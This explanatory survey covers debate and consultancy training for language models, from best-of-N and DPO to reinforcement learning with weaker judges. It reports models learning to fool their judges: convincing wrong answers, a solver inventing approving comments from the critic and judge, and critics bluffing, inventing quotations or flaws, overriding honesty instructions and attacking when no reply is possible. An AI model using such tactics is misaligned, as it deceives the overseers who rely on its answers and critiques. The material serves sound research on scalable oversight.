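Developers can also shape what debaters argue by rewarding them for winning the judge's approval. Full reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many debates and its weights change after each batch, takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings, so researchers often start with simpler methods. In best-of-N selection, the debater writes N drafts of an argument, a scoring model rates them, and only the highest-rated draft enters the debate, with no change to the debater's weights. In preference training, developers adjust the debater's weights using pairs of its own arguments, making the higher-scoring argument in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

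Neither method tells a debater what to argue. The overseer chooses the judge or scoring model, and the arguments drift towards whatever it favours.

### What selection can amplify

Suppose 5% of Alice's drafts about Captain Orlu quote the repeated cough on the radio. The chance that at least one of 16 drafts quotes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. If the scoring model always scores drafts that quote the cough above those that don't, selection raises the share of arguments quoting it from 5% to about 56%. The increase would be smaller if quoting the cough raised a draft's score only slightly, and the share would stay at 5% if it had no effect on the score.

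With 64 drafts, the chance rises to 96%. But a feature that appears in one draft in a thousand would reach only 1.6% of arguments with 16 drafts, and if Alice never quotes the cough, more drafts won't help. Selection can amplify only what the model already produces, and that includes bad habits. If 5% of Bob's drafts contain a confident falsehood that the scoring model scores highly, the falsehood also has a 96% chance of reaching his argument with 64 drafts.

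Preference training can do more than selection because it changes which drafts the debater writes. If it raised the share of Alice's drafts that include the cough from 5% to 20%, a later best-of-16 selection would have at least one such draft 97% of the time.

### Anthropic's 2023 update

In autumn 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on early attempts to select and train debaters to win. Anthropic's earlier debates had gone badly because the models failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so the researchers had two copies of Claude 2 each write a single argument about a QuALITY story without seeing the other's. The judge could not see the story.

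The researchers used best-of-N selection as a low-compute trial before training. A judge model rated each draft against a placeholder opposing argument, a single sentence that named the other answer. Debaters won more often as N increased, so the researchers then used reinforcement learning. Each debater's reward was the judge's logit (raw score) for its answer minus the logit for the other answer, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. If the judge gave answer A 80% and answer B 20%, the argument for A earned ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and the argument for B earned −1.39, regardless of which answer was correct.

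Trained debaters beat earlier versions of themselves, and best-of-N selection improved them further. Judge accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but the researchers were also training the judge on correct answers. Both figures pool results from the same range of debaters, so the gain came from the judge. With the judge held fixed, the researchers found no strong link between a debater's Elo rating and the judge's accuracy.

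There is only weak evidence about how training changed the content of the debaters' arguments. The debaters could quote as much as they liked, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training. The researcher who wrote the update read about 30 debates without knowing which model had produced them, and thought that training had taught the debaters to find better evidence and better lines of argument. If so, training changed which passages they quoted but not how much they quoted. However, this is one reader's impression, and nobody measured it.

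### More persuasive debaters

A few months later, Khan and colleagues tested selection with a wider range of debaters, building 20 from four language models by varying N and adding critique-and-refinement. In this method, a model writes several criticisms of a draft, and the debater revises it using the most helpful one. The scoring model, GPT-4-Turbo, had no access to the story, so it could reward arguments that looked convincing but could not check them against the text.

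The debaters competed in a tournament, and each received one Elo rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones. Debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when arguing correct answers. When a model debates a copy of itself, this advantage determines how often the judge is right. By the Elo formula, a 100-point advantage corresponds to 64% accuracy and a 200-point advantage to 76%. On a separate set of questions, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

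In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as N rose, and consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more than those arguing for correct ones. With best-of-16 selection, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right in 76% of debates but only 54% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, so selection can improve deceptive arguments more, and consultancy has no opponent to expose them.

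The choice of model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness and mattered more than selection. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains from selection levelled off after 16 drafts, though the run with 32 drafts also used more random sampling, which may have made the drafts worse. For the same number of calls to the debater model, best-of-N alone did better than combining the two methods.

Khan and colleagues also found that, for every base model, debaters used more verified quotations on average with best-of-N or critique-and-refinement than without them. Stronger debaters preferred longer quotations, while weaker ones repeated themselves more. One would expect the increase in verified quotations if the scoring model favoured drafts that suited a judge told to trust only those quotations. This is content control in a loose sense, since the rules rewarded a kind of evidence and the debaters supplied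 more of it. But the counts do not show whether the extra quotations were relevant.

### Learning from pairs of speeches

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) changed the debater's weights using a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, that they adapted to debates with more than one turn.

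DPO compares the model in training with a fixed copy of it from before training, called the reference model. For two speeches *y*₀ and *y*₁ written from the same prompt, the model's implied preference for *y*₀ is

P(*y*₀ over *y*₁) = σ(β[log(π(*y*₀)/π_ref(*y*₀)) − log(π(*y*₁)/π_ref(*y*₁))])

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model being trained gives to a speech *y*, π_ref(*y*) is the probability under the reference model, and σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The two models start out identical, so the preference for the better speech is 50%. Training raises it by making that speech more likely relative to the other. The constant β sets how far the model must move from the reference to reach a given preference.

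Standard DPO uses only which of two speeches won. Arnesen and colleagues had a judge that gave probabilities, so they set a target that depended on the margin, σ(γ(*C*₀ − *C*₁)), where *C* is the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer after each speech and γ was 7 for debate. They also added a small term that directly raises the probability of the better speech.

Their procedure for a two-turn debate works like this, with Alice as the debater in training:

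1. Alice writes two opening speeches. Bob writes one, which goes with both.
2. For each pair of openings, Alice writes two closing speeches and Bob writes one. This produces four complete debates.
3. The judge reads all four and gives its confidence in Alice's answer.
4. Each of Alice's closing speeches gets the confidence from its own debate. Each opening gets the average of the two debates that grew from it.

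Suppose Alice's opening about the cough leads to confidences of 90% and 70%, and her opening about the captain's character leads to 70% and 50%. The averages are 80% and 60%, so the target preference for the cough opening is σ(7 × 0.2), or about 80%. With the paper's β of 0.5, the odds of writing the cough opening rather than the other must grow about sixteenfold to reach that target. If the averages were 61% and 60%, the target would be only 52%. Standard DPO would treat the cough opening as the outright winner in both cases.

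Each debate tree yields three pairs of speeches, one for the openings and two for the closings. Covering both sides of 1,252 questions produced 7,512 pairs per round of training. If 5% of speeches have some feature, about 9.5% of pairs will contain exactly one speech with it, so the model could learn about that feature from only about 700 pairs. Like selection, the method works only if the model sometimes produces the feature. Training can then make the feature more common before the next round of sampling. Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds.

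Arnesen and colleagues also tried other ways of turning the judge's confidence into reward. Using log-odds makes a rise from 98% to 99% worth about 18 times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%, so a debater gains most by removing the last doubts of a nearly certain judge. With plain probability, both rises are worth the same. Models trained with log-odds won 42% of debates against models trained with plain probability, and those trained with the logarithm of the confidence won 41%. All three versions clearly beat standard DPO. The researchers compared these rewards by win rate, so it remains unknown whether the rewards led to different arguments.

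The debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Before preference training, it learned to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, 564 from the human debates run by Michael and colleagues and 2,010 from GPT-4-Turbo. Each GPT-4-Turbo speech was the one a scoring model rated highest out of 32, so that model's scores had already shaped the debater before preference training began. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. Without that training, it had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they argued for the correct answer only half the time.

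### How debate-trained and consultancy-trained arguments differed

Training made both the debater and the consultant more convincing. The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and the share of consultancies in which the judge sided with the consultant rose from 36% to about half. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points during debate training (*p* < 10⁻⁶) but showed no trend during consultancy training. The improvement appeared on both easier and harder questions. Arnesen and colleagues did not use correct answers in the debaters' reward.

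The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words in its speeches than its starting version did. The trained consultant quoted 70% less, although this drop was barely statistically significant because the amounts varied so much. The consultant also became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

To see whether the models had learned to exploit the judge that rewarded them in training, Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, which had no special training, judge the same models. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that some of what consultants learned appealed only to the original judge. Consultancy training therefore seems to have encouraged some judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right.

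Quoting more did not always mean that debaters supported their claims better. In one published debate between two copies of the fully trained model, the question was why a family was travelling through space. One debater wrote that the story explicitly describes a missionary journey to colonise planets, and quoted a woman who looks forward to having as many babies as she wants. The other wrote that the motive was explicitly money, and quoted a grandfather complaining that his relatives want his fortune. Both had learned to attach a passage to a claim, but neither passage states why the family is travelling, and both support much less than the debaters said they did.

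Nor did training produce rebuttals that helped the judge. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy, all using the same consultants:

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Single consultancy | One consultant's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, with the two judgements averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' cases together | 75% |
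| Debate | Both sides' cases together, with replies | 77% |

Judges benefited mostly from seeing both sides' evidence. They were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. Debaters wrote passages that looked like refutations, but there is little sign that these affected verdicts, so rewarding debaters for winning does not seem to have produced useful rebuttals.

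The one-turn experiments also give the best evidence that the training reward, rather than the format of the exchange, shaped the speeches. With a single turn, the judge reads two independently written speeches in both debate and double consultancy, so the models differ only in their training. During debate training, the judge always had a rival speech for comparison, which it never had during consultancy training. Judges were equally accurate with both kinds of model at the start. From halfway through training onwards, they were more accurate with every debate-trained version than with any consultancy-trained one, and the difference was significant except against the final consultant. This is probably because a bare assertion looks weaker next to a rival speech full of quotations, so debate training rewarded the use of evidence.

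The quotation result still conflicts with Anthropic's. Both experiments rewarded debaters for persuading a judge that trusted verified quotations, but quotation nearly doubled with Llama and stayed constant with Claude 2. Claude 2 may already have been quoting as much as was useful, while the smaller Llama model had more to learn. Whatever the reason, an overseer can't predict from the reward alone how much a particular feature of the arguments will change.

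### Selecting solutions, critiques and rebuttals

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, revisited best-of-N selection with newer models and tested how selection affects each speaker. Its debates used the generator and critic format, with the generator called the proposer. In some versions, the proposer also wrote a rebuttal. The tasks were competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F that the proposer had to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and further tests used GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2. The judges were weaker open models.

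The researchers measured proposer accuracy, the chance that the solution chosen by selection is correct. This differs from judge accuracy because a judge can make many mistakes and still push selection towards better solutions. Proposer accuracy also directly measures one part of debate content, the position the proposer ends up defending.

For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500. After each complete exchange, the judge gave a probability that the solution was correct. The researchers then worked backwards to calculate which rebuttals the proposer would select, which critiques would then hurt each solution most, and which solutions would do best against those critiques.

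The researchers reused the same samples to simulate each level of selection. If 50 solutions are ranked from worst to best, the probability that best-of-*n* picks the one with rank *r* is (*r*/50)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*n*. It picks the top solution 18% of the time with *n* = 10 and 33% of the time with *n* = 20. The results get noisier as selection gets stronger because they depend on fewer of the samples.

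Best-of-10 selection raised accuracy by 20 to 40%, though not under every protocol. When the proposer faced the judge alone, selection helped on the grid puzzles, but it led to judge hacking on the programming problems, where solutions won more often but fewer were correct. Adding a critic countered judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs, lowering the proposer's win rate and raising its accuracy. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it lowered accuracy and made the proposer win more often.

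Extra rounds also add text, so the researchers gave a lone proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but extra thinking helped more than debate on Lean.

Surprisingly, selecting the critic's best arguments hardly changed proposer accuracy. An ordinary prompted critic did about as well as one whose critiques the judge found most damaging, and the same was true of rebuttals. Both sides improve together in full self-play, but almost all of the benefit here came from improving the proposer against an unchanged critic. The researchers don't rule out a small gain from critic training, because the main experiment had only 28 questions, all chosen because Sonnet often failed them, and the margin of error was wide. Another 30 questions, chosen more randomly, gave a similar pattern.

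A follow-up analysis, posted as a comment on the results, found that the supposedly unselected critic was really an average over many critiques of each solution, which makes the judge's score much less noisy. It found that this averaging had a large effect, while picking the harshest critique added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. A debate with a single critique would not benefit from averaging.

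On five of the ten programming problems, stronger selection favoured critics that had found an input on which the program fails, and accuracy rose. On one problem, even the best critic could not find such an input, and stronger selection lowered accuracy.

One of Arcadia Alignment's examples also shows that a counterexample can convince a judge even when its arithmetic is wrong. The program used a guessed formula to calculate how many steps a random walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. A weak critic tried a centre with two neighbours, calculated six steps, and conceded that the formula gives the same answer. Another critic, whom the judge found completely convincing, tried the same case and said the answer was four. The correct answer is five, because the walker's first step reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on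 average. The program therefore does fail on this input, and the judge was right to reject it. Someone coding the critiques would count the second one as a success if they checked only the verdict or whether the critic had named a failing input.

### Rewards from a judge without the answer

All these debaters had a rival, or at least a critic. Two experiments from 2026 tested the same kinds of reward without one. In both, a model judged its own work without a reference answer. No participant had to defend a rival answer or reply to an opponent, so neither experiment was a standard two-sided debate.

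*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems. Each model wrote several answers to each question, judged them itself, and then learned through DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The models had to answer without lengthy reasoning, which kept their accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. Zhou calls this self-play but notes that it resembles consultancy more than debate.

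After two rounds of training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Its wrong answers became shorter and tidier but still contained arithmetic mistakes. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 89% after, so the answers had become more convincing and the judge had not simply become more lenient. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy stayed the same.

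The trained model also fooled other judges. Gemma 3 12B accepted 92% of its wrong answers, up from 76%. When Zhou required three judges from different model families to agree, they still accepted at least 55% of them. This is more worrying than the judge hacking Arnesen and colleagues found in consultants, whose tricks worked less well on a second judge.

Zhou also shows when such a gap can arise. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's approval rate exceeds the model's accuracy by (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*, which is at most 1 − *a*. The judge can therefore overrate a model that is right 20% of the time by up to 80 percentage points, but one that is right 84% of the time by at most 16. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy was similarly high and the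 gap was about 9 points.

Selection alone had a similar effect on programming problems. In Zhou's experiment, a small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and selected the ones it judged best. The gap between approval and accuracy grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. This resembles Arcadia Alignment's result for a proposer facing a judge with no critic. Zhou did not test whether adding a critic would help.

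Zhou found a remedy in the judging procedure. When the judge was told to recompute the answer before scoring, it still accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before making any comparison reduced this to 1.2%. When Zhou trained with a judge that had to solve each problem without seeing the model's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward stopped the model from learning to mislead, but the model's accuracy in mathematics still didn't improve. The remedy also requires a judge that can solve the problem, and debate is meant largely for cases where the judge can't. On the programming problems, committing to an answer first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one worse.

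De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarded argument quality itself. They took 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that the two duties in each could not both be met. Gemma 4 (about 4 billion effective parameters) argued each dilemma from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. It wrote eight arguments per prompt, then judged which was better in every pair, viewing each pair in both orders. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, giving more reward to arguments that won more comparisons.

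All eight arguments in a group came from the same ethical theory, and none responded to another. The judge agreed with human ratings of argument quality in 78.5% of the pairs where its preference was consistent, which is some evidence that it was competent.

The reward changed how the model argued under all five theories. The model used "must" and "should" much more often, wrote fewer "because" and "even if" clauses, and stated obligations where it had previously weighed considerations. Part of this change is tone, but the model also made fewer concessions, which an overseer might want to keep. The model did not become more committed to any theory, and it used fewer Kantian terms than before when it argued from Kant's ethics. Answers also grew from about 780 to 1,078 words despite a length penalty, because the penalty compared each answer only with the seven others in its group and had no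 effect when all eight grew together.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model's moral judgement on new material:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
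| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgement did not improve on any validity measure tested. It still tended to side with whoever told the story, and it became slightly worse at interpreting fables. Evaluation with a larger judge confirmed that it accepted users' framing more often. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict accepts the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one.

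The size of these effects is uncertain because each version of the training was run only once and no human rated the trained model's arguments. The main pattern also appeared in two variants of the experiment, one that used synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning.

Prompting alone produced much of the change. With four chosen examples in its prompt, the original model changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time when the options swapped places. It also sided with the storyteller less often, in 26.8% of cases, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0%, far more than after any of the training runs.

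## Reinforcement learning with a weaker judge

In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which tests whether an opponent can stop a model from learning to fool its judge. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In the main experiment, they used reference answers only to measure the results.

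The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. The debater was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems (problems kept out of training). The debater started slightly below that but soon overtook it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of training. The judge could still have solved most of the problems itself, unlike a person overseeing a far more capable system.

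### One training step

In the basic version of the debate, Alice writes a solution and Bob criticises it:

1. Alice reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique. Alice and Bob share the same weights and differ only in their prompts.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, but neither debater's private reasoning, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
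4. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of votes for her, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
5. Bob loses some of his reward if his critique exceeds the word limit, in proportion to the excess. A debater that doesn't set out its private reasoning in the required format gets −1, whatever the votes.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the shared weights. The judge's weights never change.

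In each debate, the program picks one turn at random and trains only that turn. If it picks Bob's, Alice writes one solution, Bob writes several critiques of it, and the judge sees each critique. Because the solution is the same, any difference in reward comes from the critiques or from chance variation in the votes, and only the critiques affect the weights. If the program picks Alice's turn, she writes several solutions and each gets its own critique, so she learns which solutions hold up against Bob's critiques.

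About half of each batch trains Alice and the other half trains Bob. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep training stable. Debate therefore took longer than training Alice alone to reach its best accuracy.

### Why the critic stopped confirming correct answers

Bob's default prompt calls him an "Honest Broker" whose primary duty is to the truth. It tells him to explain the decisive error if Alice is wrong and to confirm her solution if she is right. The reward depends only on the judge's votes, so it doesn't measure whether he follows these instructions.

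Suppose Alice's answer is correct. If Bob honestly confirms it, all eight votes go to Alice and his reward is 0. If he instead complains that the problem never says whether the numbers are real or complex, perhaps two votes switch to him and his reward is 0.25. Training therefore makes complaints like this more likely, even though Bob still loses the debate six votes to two and disobeys his prompt.

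A reward based on the majority verdict would have been zero for the complaint. Averaging the votes gives both debaters a smoother signal to learn from, but it also rewards Bob for creating partial doubt.

When Alice is wrong, the same reward can favour honesty. If Bob would win seven votes by explaining her decisive error and three by complaining about her wording, he gains 0.5 by explaining the error instead. The reward therefore encourages him to look for real errors and, if there are none, to make up objections. To make confirmation the better choice for Bob in the example above, a developer could penalise false objections. If a checker caught half of them, the penalty would have to be more than 0.5 to outweigh the gain of 0.25. But the checker would have to recognise that an objection was false, which the judge already had trouble doing.

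Bob's behaviour changed in line with this arithmetic. He often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training. He learned to point out steps that Alice had actually skipped, and also to nitpick ambiguities in the wording of the problem. The nitpicking sometimes won him a few votes but rarely a majority.

The researchers also tried a prompt that told Bob to give the strongest evidence against Alice's solution. If he found no error, he was to point the judge to the part that most needed checking, without suggesting that the solution was correct. After training, this critic behaved the same way as the one told to confirm correct work.

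This is the clearest case so far of a reward overriding an instruction about content, but we don't know how completely it did so. The researchers analysed the transcripts partly by hand and partly automatically, and they don't report how often each critic confirmed a correct solution. Giving both trained critics the same correct solutions and counting the confirmations would answer the question.

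### Accuracy and the judge's verdicts

The researchers compared debate with two ways of training Alice alone, one using the judge's votes and one using the reference answers. Training with the reference answers gives a rough ceiling, since it rewards her only for being right.

| Training method | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% | 71.7% |
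| Debate, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded for verified answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, which is 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge's rewards and training on verified answers. The researchers care more that accuracy in debate stayed near its peak as training continued. When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell. The judge's MCC, which measures how well its verdicts track correctness, also fell steadily, whereas in debate it stayed stable for much longer. An overseer without reference answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that holds its peak is safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

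The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers pooled three runs of Alice alone that differed only in random seed, and four debate runs with different word limits or prompts. They justify pooling the debate runs by saying that their training curves and peaks were similar. They put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, which is overconfident because their samples were correlated. If the true standard errors were twice as large, the probability would be about 93%; if they were three times as large, as in Miller's example from a reading test, it would be about 84%.

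There was also only one run with verified answers, so the ceiling used to calculate the 45% is uncertain. If that run's true peak was 75.9%, the lower end of its interval, debate recovered about two thirds of the gap.

### What the debaters learned to write

One of Alice's late solutions shows what she learned without an opponent. In the problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters in order to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon.

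Alice counted the sets of earlier letters that might still be on the pile and answered 128, but the correct answer is 704. She had assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch. The secretary might have typed it before lunch, or might receive it later in the afternoon. For example, if letters 2 and 5 are still on the pile, there are four possible orders, and Alice counted only one.

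Alice followed her argument with invented comments from Bob and the judge, neither of whom had spoken. In these comments, Bob "can't find flaws" and the judge called the reasoning simple and correct. The real judge repeated her count and accepted it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained such impersonation, and by 60% almost all did. During training, the judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

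With a real Bob in the debate, Alice did not develop these habits, though she still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Impersonation may have stopped being useful once the judge could read Bob's actual position. This result shows that an opponent can keep a feature out of a debater's writing without any rule against it, though it isn't content control in the strict sense because nobody had chosen impersonation as a target beforehand.

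Such habits may spread easily from problem to problem. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, Alice's accuracy on new problems fell more than her ability to convince the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A model might therefore learn to use a trick everywhere after training on only a few problems where it works.

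Bob's writing was worst when the judge was weakest. In another experiment, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning in private and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Bob then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. His valid critiques were mostly about copying errors. A program like the one that checks quotations from a story could have caught the invented quotations, because Alice's solution was in the transcript, but not false claims about what the solution meant.

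In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's team say that Bob may lie as long as Alice's solutions get better, because they would deploy only Alice's first turn. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as hard as he can whether or not his client is guilty. But they admit that Bob fell short of even this ideal, using capital letters and demanding that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw. People who read the critiques to audit a solution or to understand why the judge rejected it need Bob to be more honest.

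### Instructions to give wrong answers

The researchers also tested whether the reward could override a harmful instruction. They told Alice to solve each problem privately, then write a convincing solution with one subtle error and a wrong final answer.

At first Alice complied, often clumsily. One problem asked for the smallest whole number *n* for which *n*, its square root, its cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different after rounding down. Alice tried a shortcut, which gave no solution in the five cases she checked, and then answered 1,024 without explanation. The correct answer is 4,096, because the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2. In other solutions she revealed that she was supposed to answer wrongly.

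Later in training, Alice ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly. Her peak accuracy was similar to that of a model with the ordinary prompt, whether she trained in a debate or alone. With the weakened judge and no opponent, she abandoned the instruction about 20% of the way through training, then began learning to fool the judge. The researchers think solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

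With the weakened judge, Bob also received a harmful prompt that told him to defend Alice's wrong solutions and invent flaws in her correct ones. His reward depends on votes against Alice, so defending her wrong solutions lowers it, while inventing flaws raises it. Early in training, he often conceded to Alice when her mathematics was plainly flawed. Later he invented arithmetic errors and bluffed frequently, and training did not correct this. The judge believed him and made worse decisions, although Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

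Training removed instructions that lost votes and kept those that won them. An overseer can't rely on the reward to remove a harmful instruction, or to preserve a good one, without working out which votes the instruction wins or loses. The test was also mild, as the researchers acknowledge. A prompt to answer wrongly is probably easier to train away than a model's already learned tendency to mislead.

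### What the controls cost

Word limits made the biggest difference. In preliminary runs without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. With limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, training was stable and peak accuracy was similar. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy held.

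A short critique may leave out the explanation a weak judge needs. Bob correctly objected, within a 100-word limit, that Alice's cubic equation had too few real roots. But he didn't show why, so the judge had to verify the objection over several pages of its own working. A judge that couldn't do the algebra would have had to take Bob's word for it, without knowing whether he was bluffing. A word limit restricts honest explanations as well as empty rhetoric, and the researchers didn't test any way of separating the two.

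The weakened judge was most accurate with a rebuttal from Alice, less accurate with a critique alone and least accurate with no critic. With a rebuttal, Alice's accuracy was nearly as high as in a two-turn debate before a normal judge. The extra turn did not help the normal judge.

In one debate, Alice correctly solved a problem about exponents, and Bob asked the judge to look carefully at her derivative without naming an error. Alice replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the weakened judge accepted her answer. The researchers call Bob's critique a bluff, but the attacking prompt tells a critic to write something very similar when he finds no flaw, so Bob may have been following instructions if he had that prompt.

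The rebuttal makes each debate longer and adds a turn to train. Alice also learned to use capital letters and accusations in it, which the researchers had hoped to avoid. But they found that the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had her rebuttal.

Researchers can also train Bob alongside Alice, since an unchanging critic might miss errors that Alice learns to hide. In preliminary experiments, debates with a frozen critic did no better than training Alice alone, and sometimes did worse. The researchers conclude that training both players is essential. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, however, most of the benefit came from improving the proposer against an unchanged critic. The results may be compatible, because choosing among 50 drafts gives a model much less opportunity to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses than a long training run does. The comparison deserves a proper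 test, since the frozen-critic runs were preliminary and an ordinary critic takes few resources.

Besides slowing Alice's learning, training both players with one set of weights may let progress in one role interfere with the other. Separate weights would avoid this but require twice the memory.

Two simpler controls failed. When the researchers showed the judge a pair of Alice's solutions and asked which was better, Alice learned to fool the judge even faster. Arnesen and colleagues had found that judges benefit from seeing the cases for both sides, but in that study the two consultants argued for different answers. Two solutions from the same model may share the same mistake, and neither includes a criticism of the other. When the researchers required Alice to write short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because she spent effort on the format instead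 of the mathematics.

### Rewarding the critic for the truth

Since the ordinary reward encourages Bob to attack correct solutions, one remedy is to reward him only when the judge reaches the right verdict. The researchers tried this using reference answers and a frozen Alice. If her solution was correct, Bob now gained by confirming it, in line with the Honest Broker prompt.

Bob's reward rose slowly. In a parallel test with no judge to persuade, he only had to say whether Alice was right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. He could therefore tell many correct solutions from incorrect ones, but he struggled to learn to persuade the judge.

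The researchers suggest that the judge was too noisy or too stubborn. When it evaluated the answer 1,024, for example, it rounded the eighth root down to 1, declared that 1,024 was the known correct answer, then found its mistake and rejected the solution. If chance can decide such an evaluation, Bob can learn little from eight votes about whether his critique helped. He can learn even less from a stubborn judge, whose votes hardly change whatever he writes.

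Bob may also have little to gain on many problems. If seven of eight votes are already correct without him, a perfect critique can add only 0.125 to his reward. Developers could concentrate on problems the judge usually gets wrong, but they would need reference answers to identify these problems.

The researchers did not analyse what these critics wrote, so we don't know whether the new reward made their arguments more honest. It would be useful to compare how often these critics and the ordinary critics confirmed correct solutions. Even if the reward worked, a developer could use it only on problems with known answers and would have to hope that the honesty carried over to other problems.

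### When the critic takes over the debate

A team in MATS, a research training programme for AI safety, ran a similar experiment in 2026 and found that the judge's performance suffered more. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, to propose and criticise solutions to the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of the Qwen model. Debates had either two turns, a proposal and a critique, or four, adding a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

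With the weak judge, both versions produced more accurate proposals than training a consultant without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on verified answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods differed little. All these results come from a single random seed.

The judge's verdicts became less accurate even as the proposals improved. In the four-turn debates with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every proposal inadequate in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first, then denounce the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth, but this evidently did not prevent the behavior.

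A proposer can still improve under such a judge. Suppose the judge accepts 12% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions are rejected, but their average reward is three times that of wrong ones, so training still makes correct solutions more likely. Improvement would stop only if the critic made the judge reject correct and wrong solutions at the same rate.

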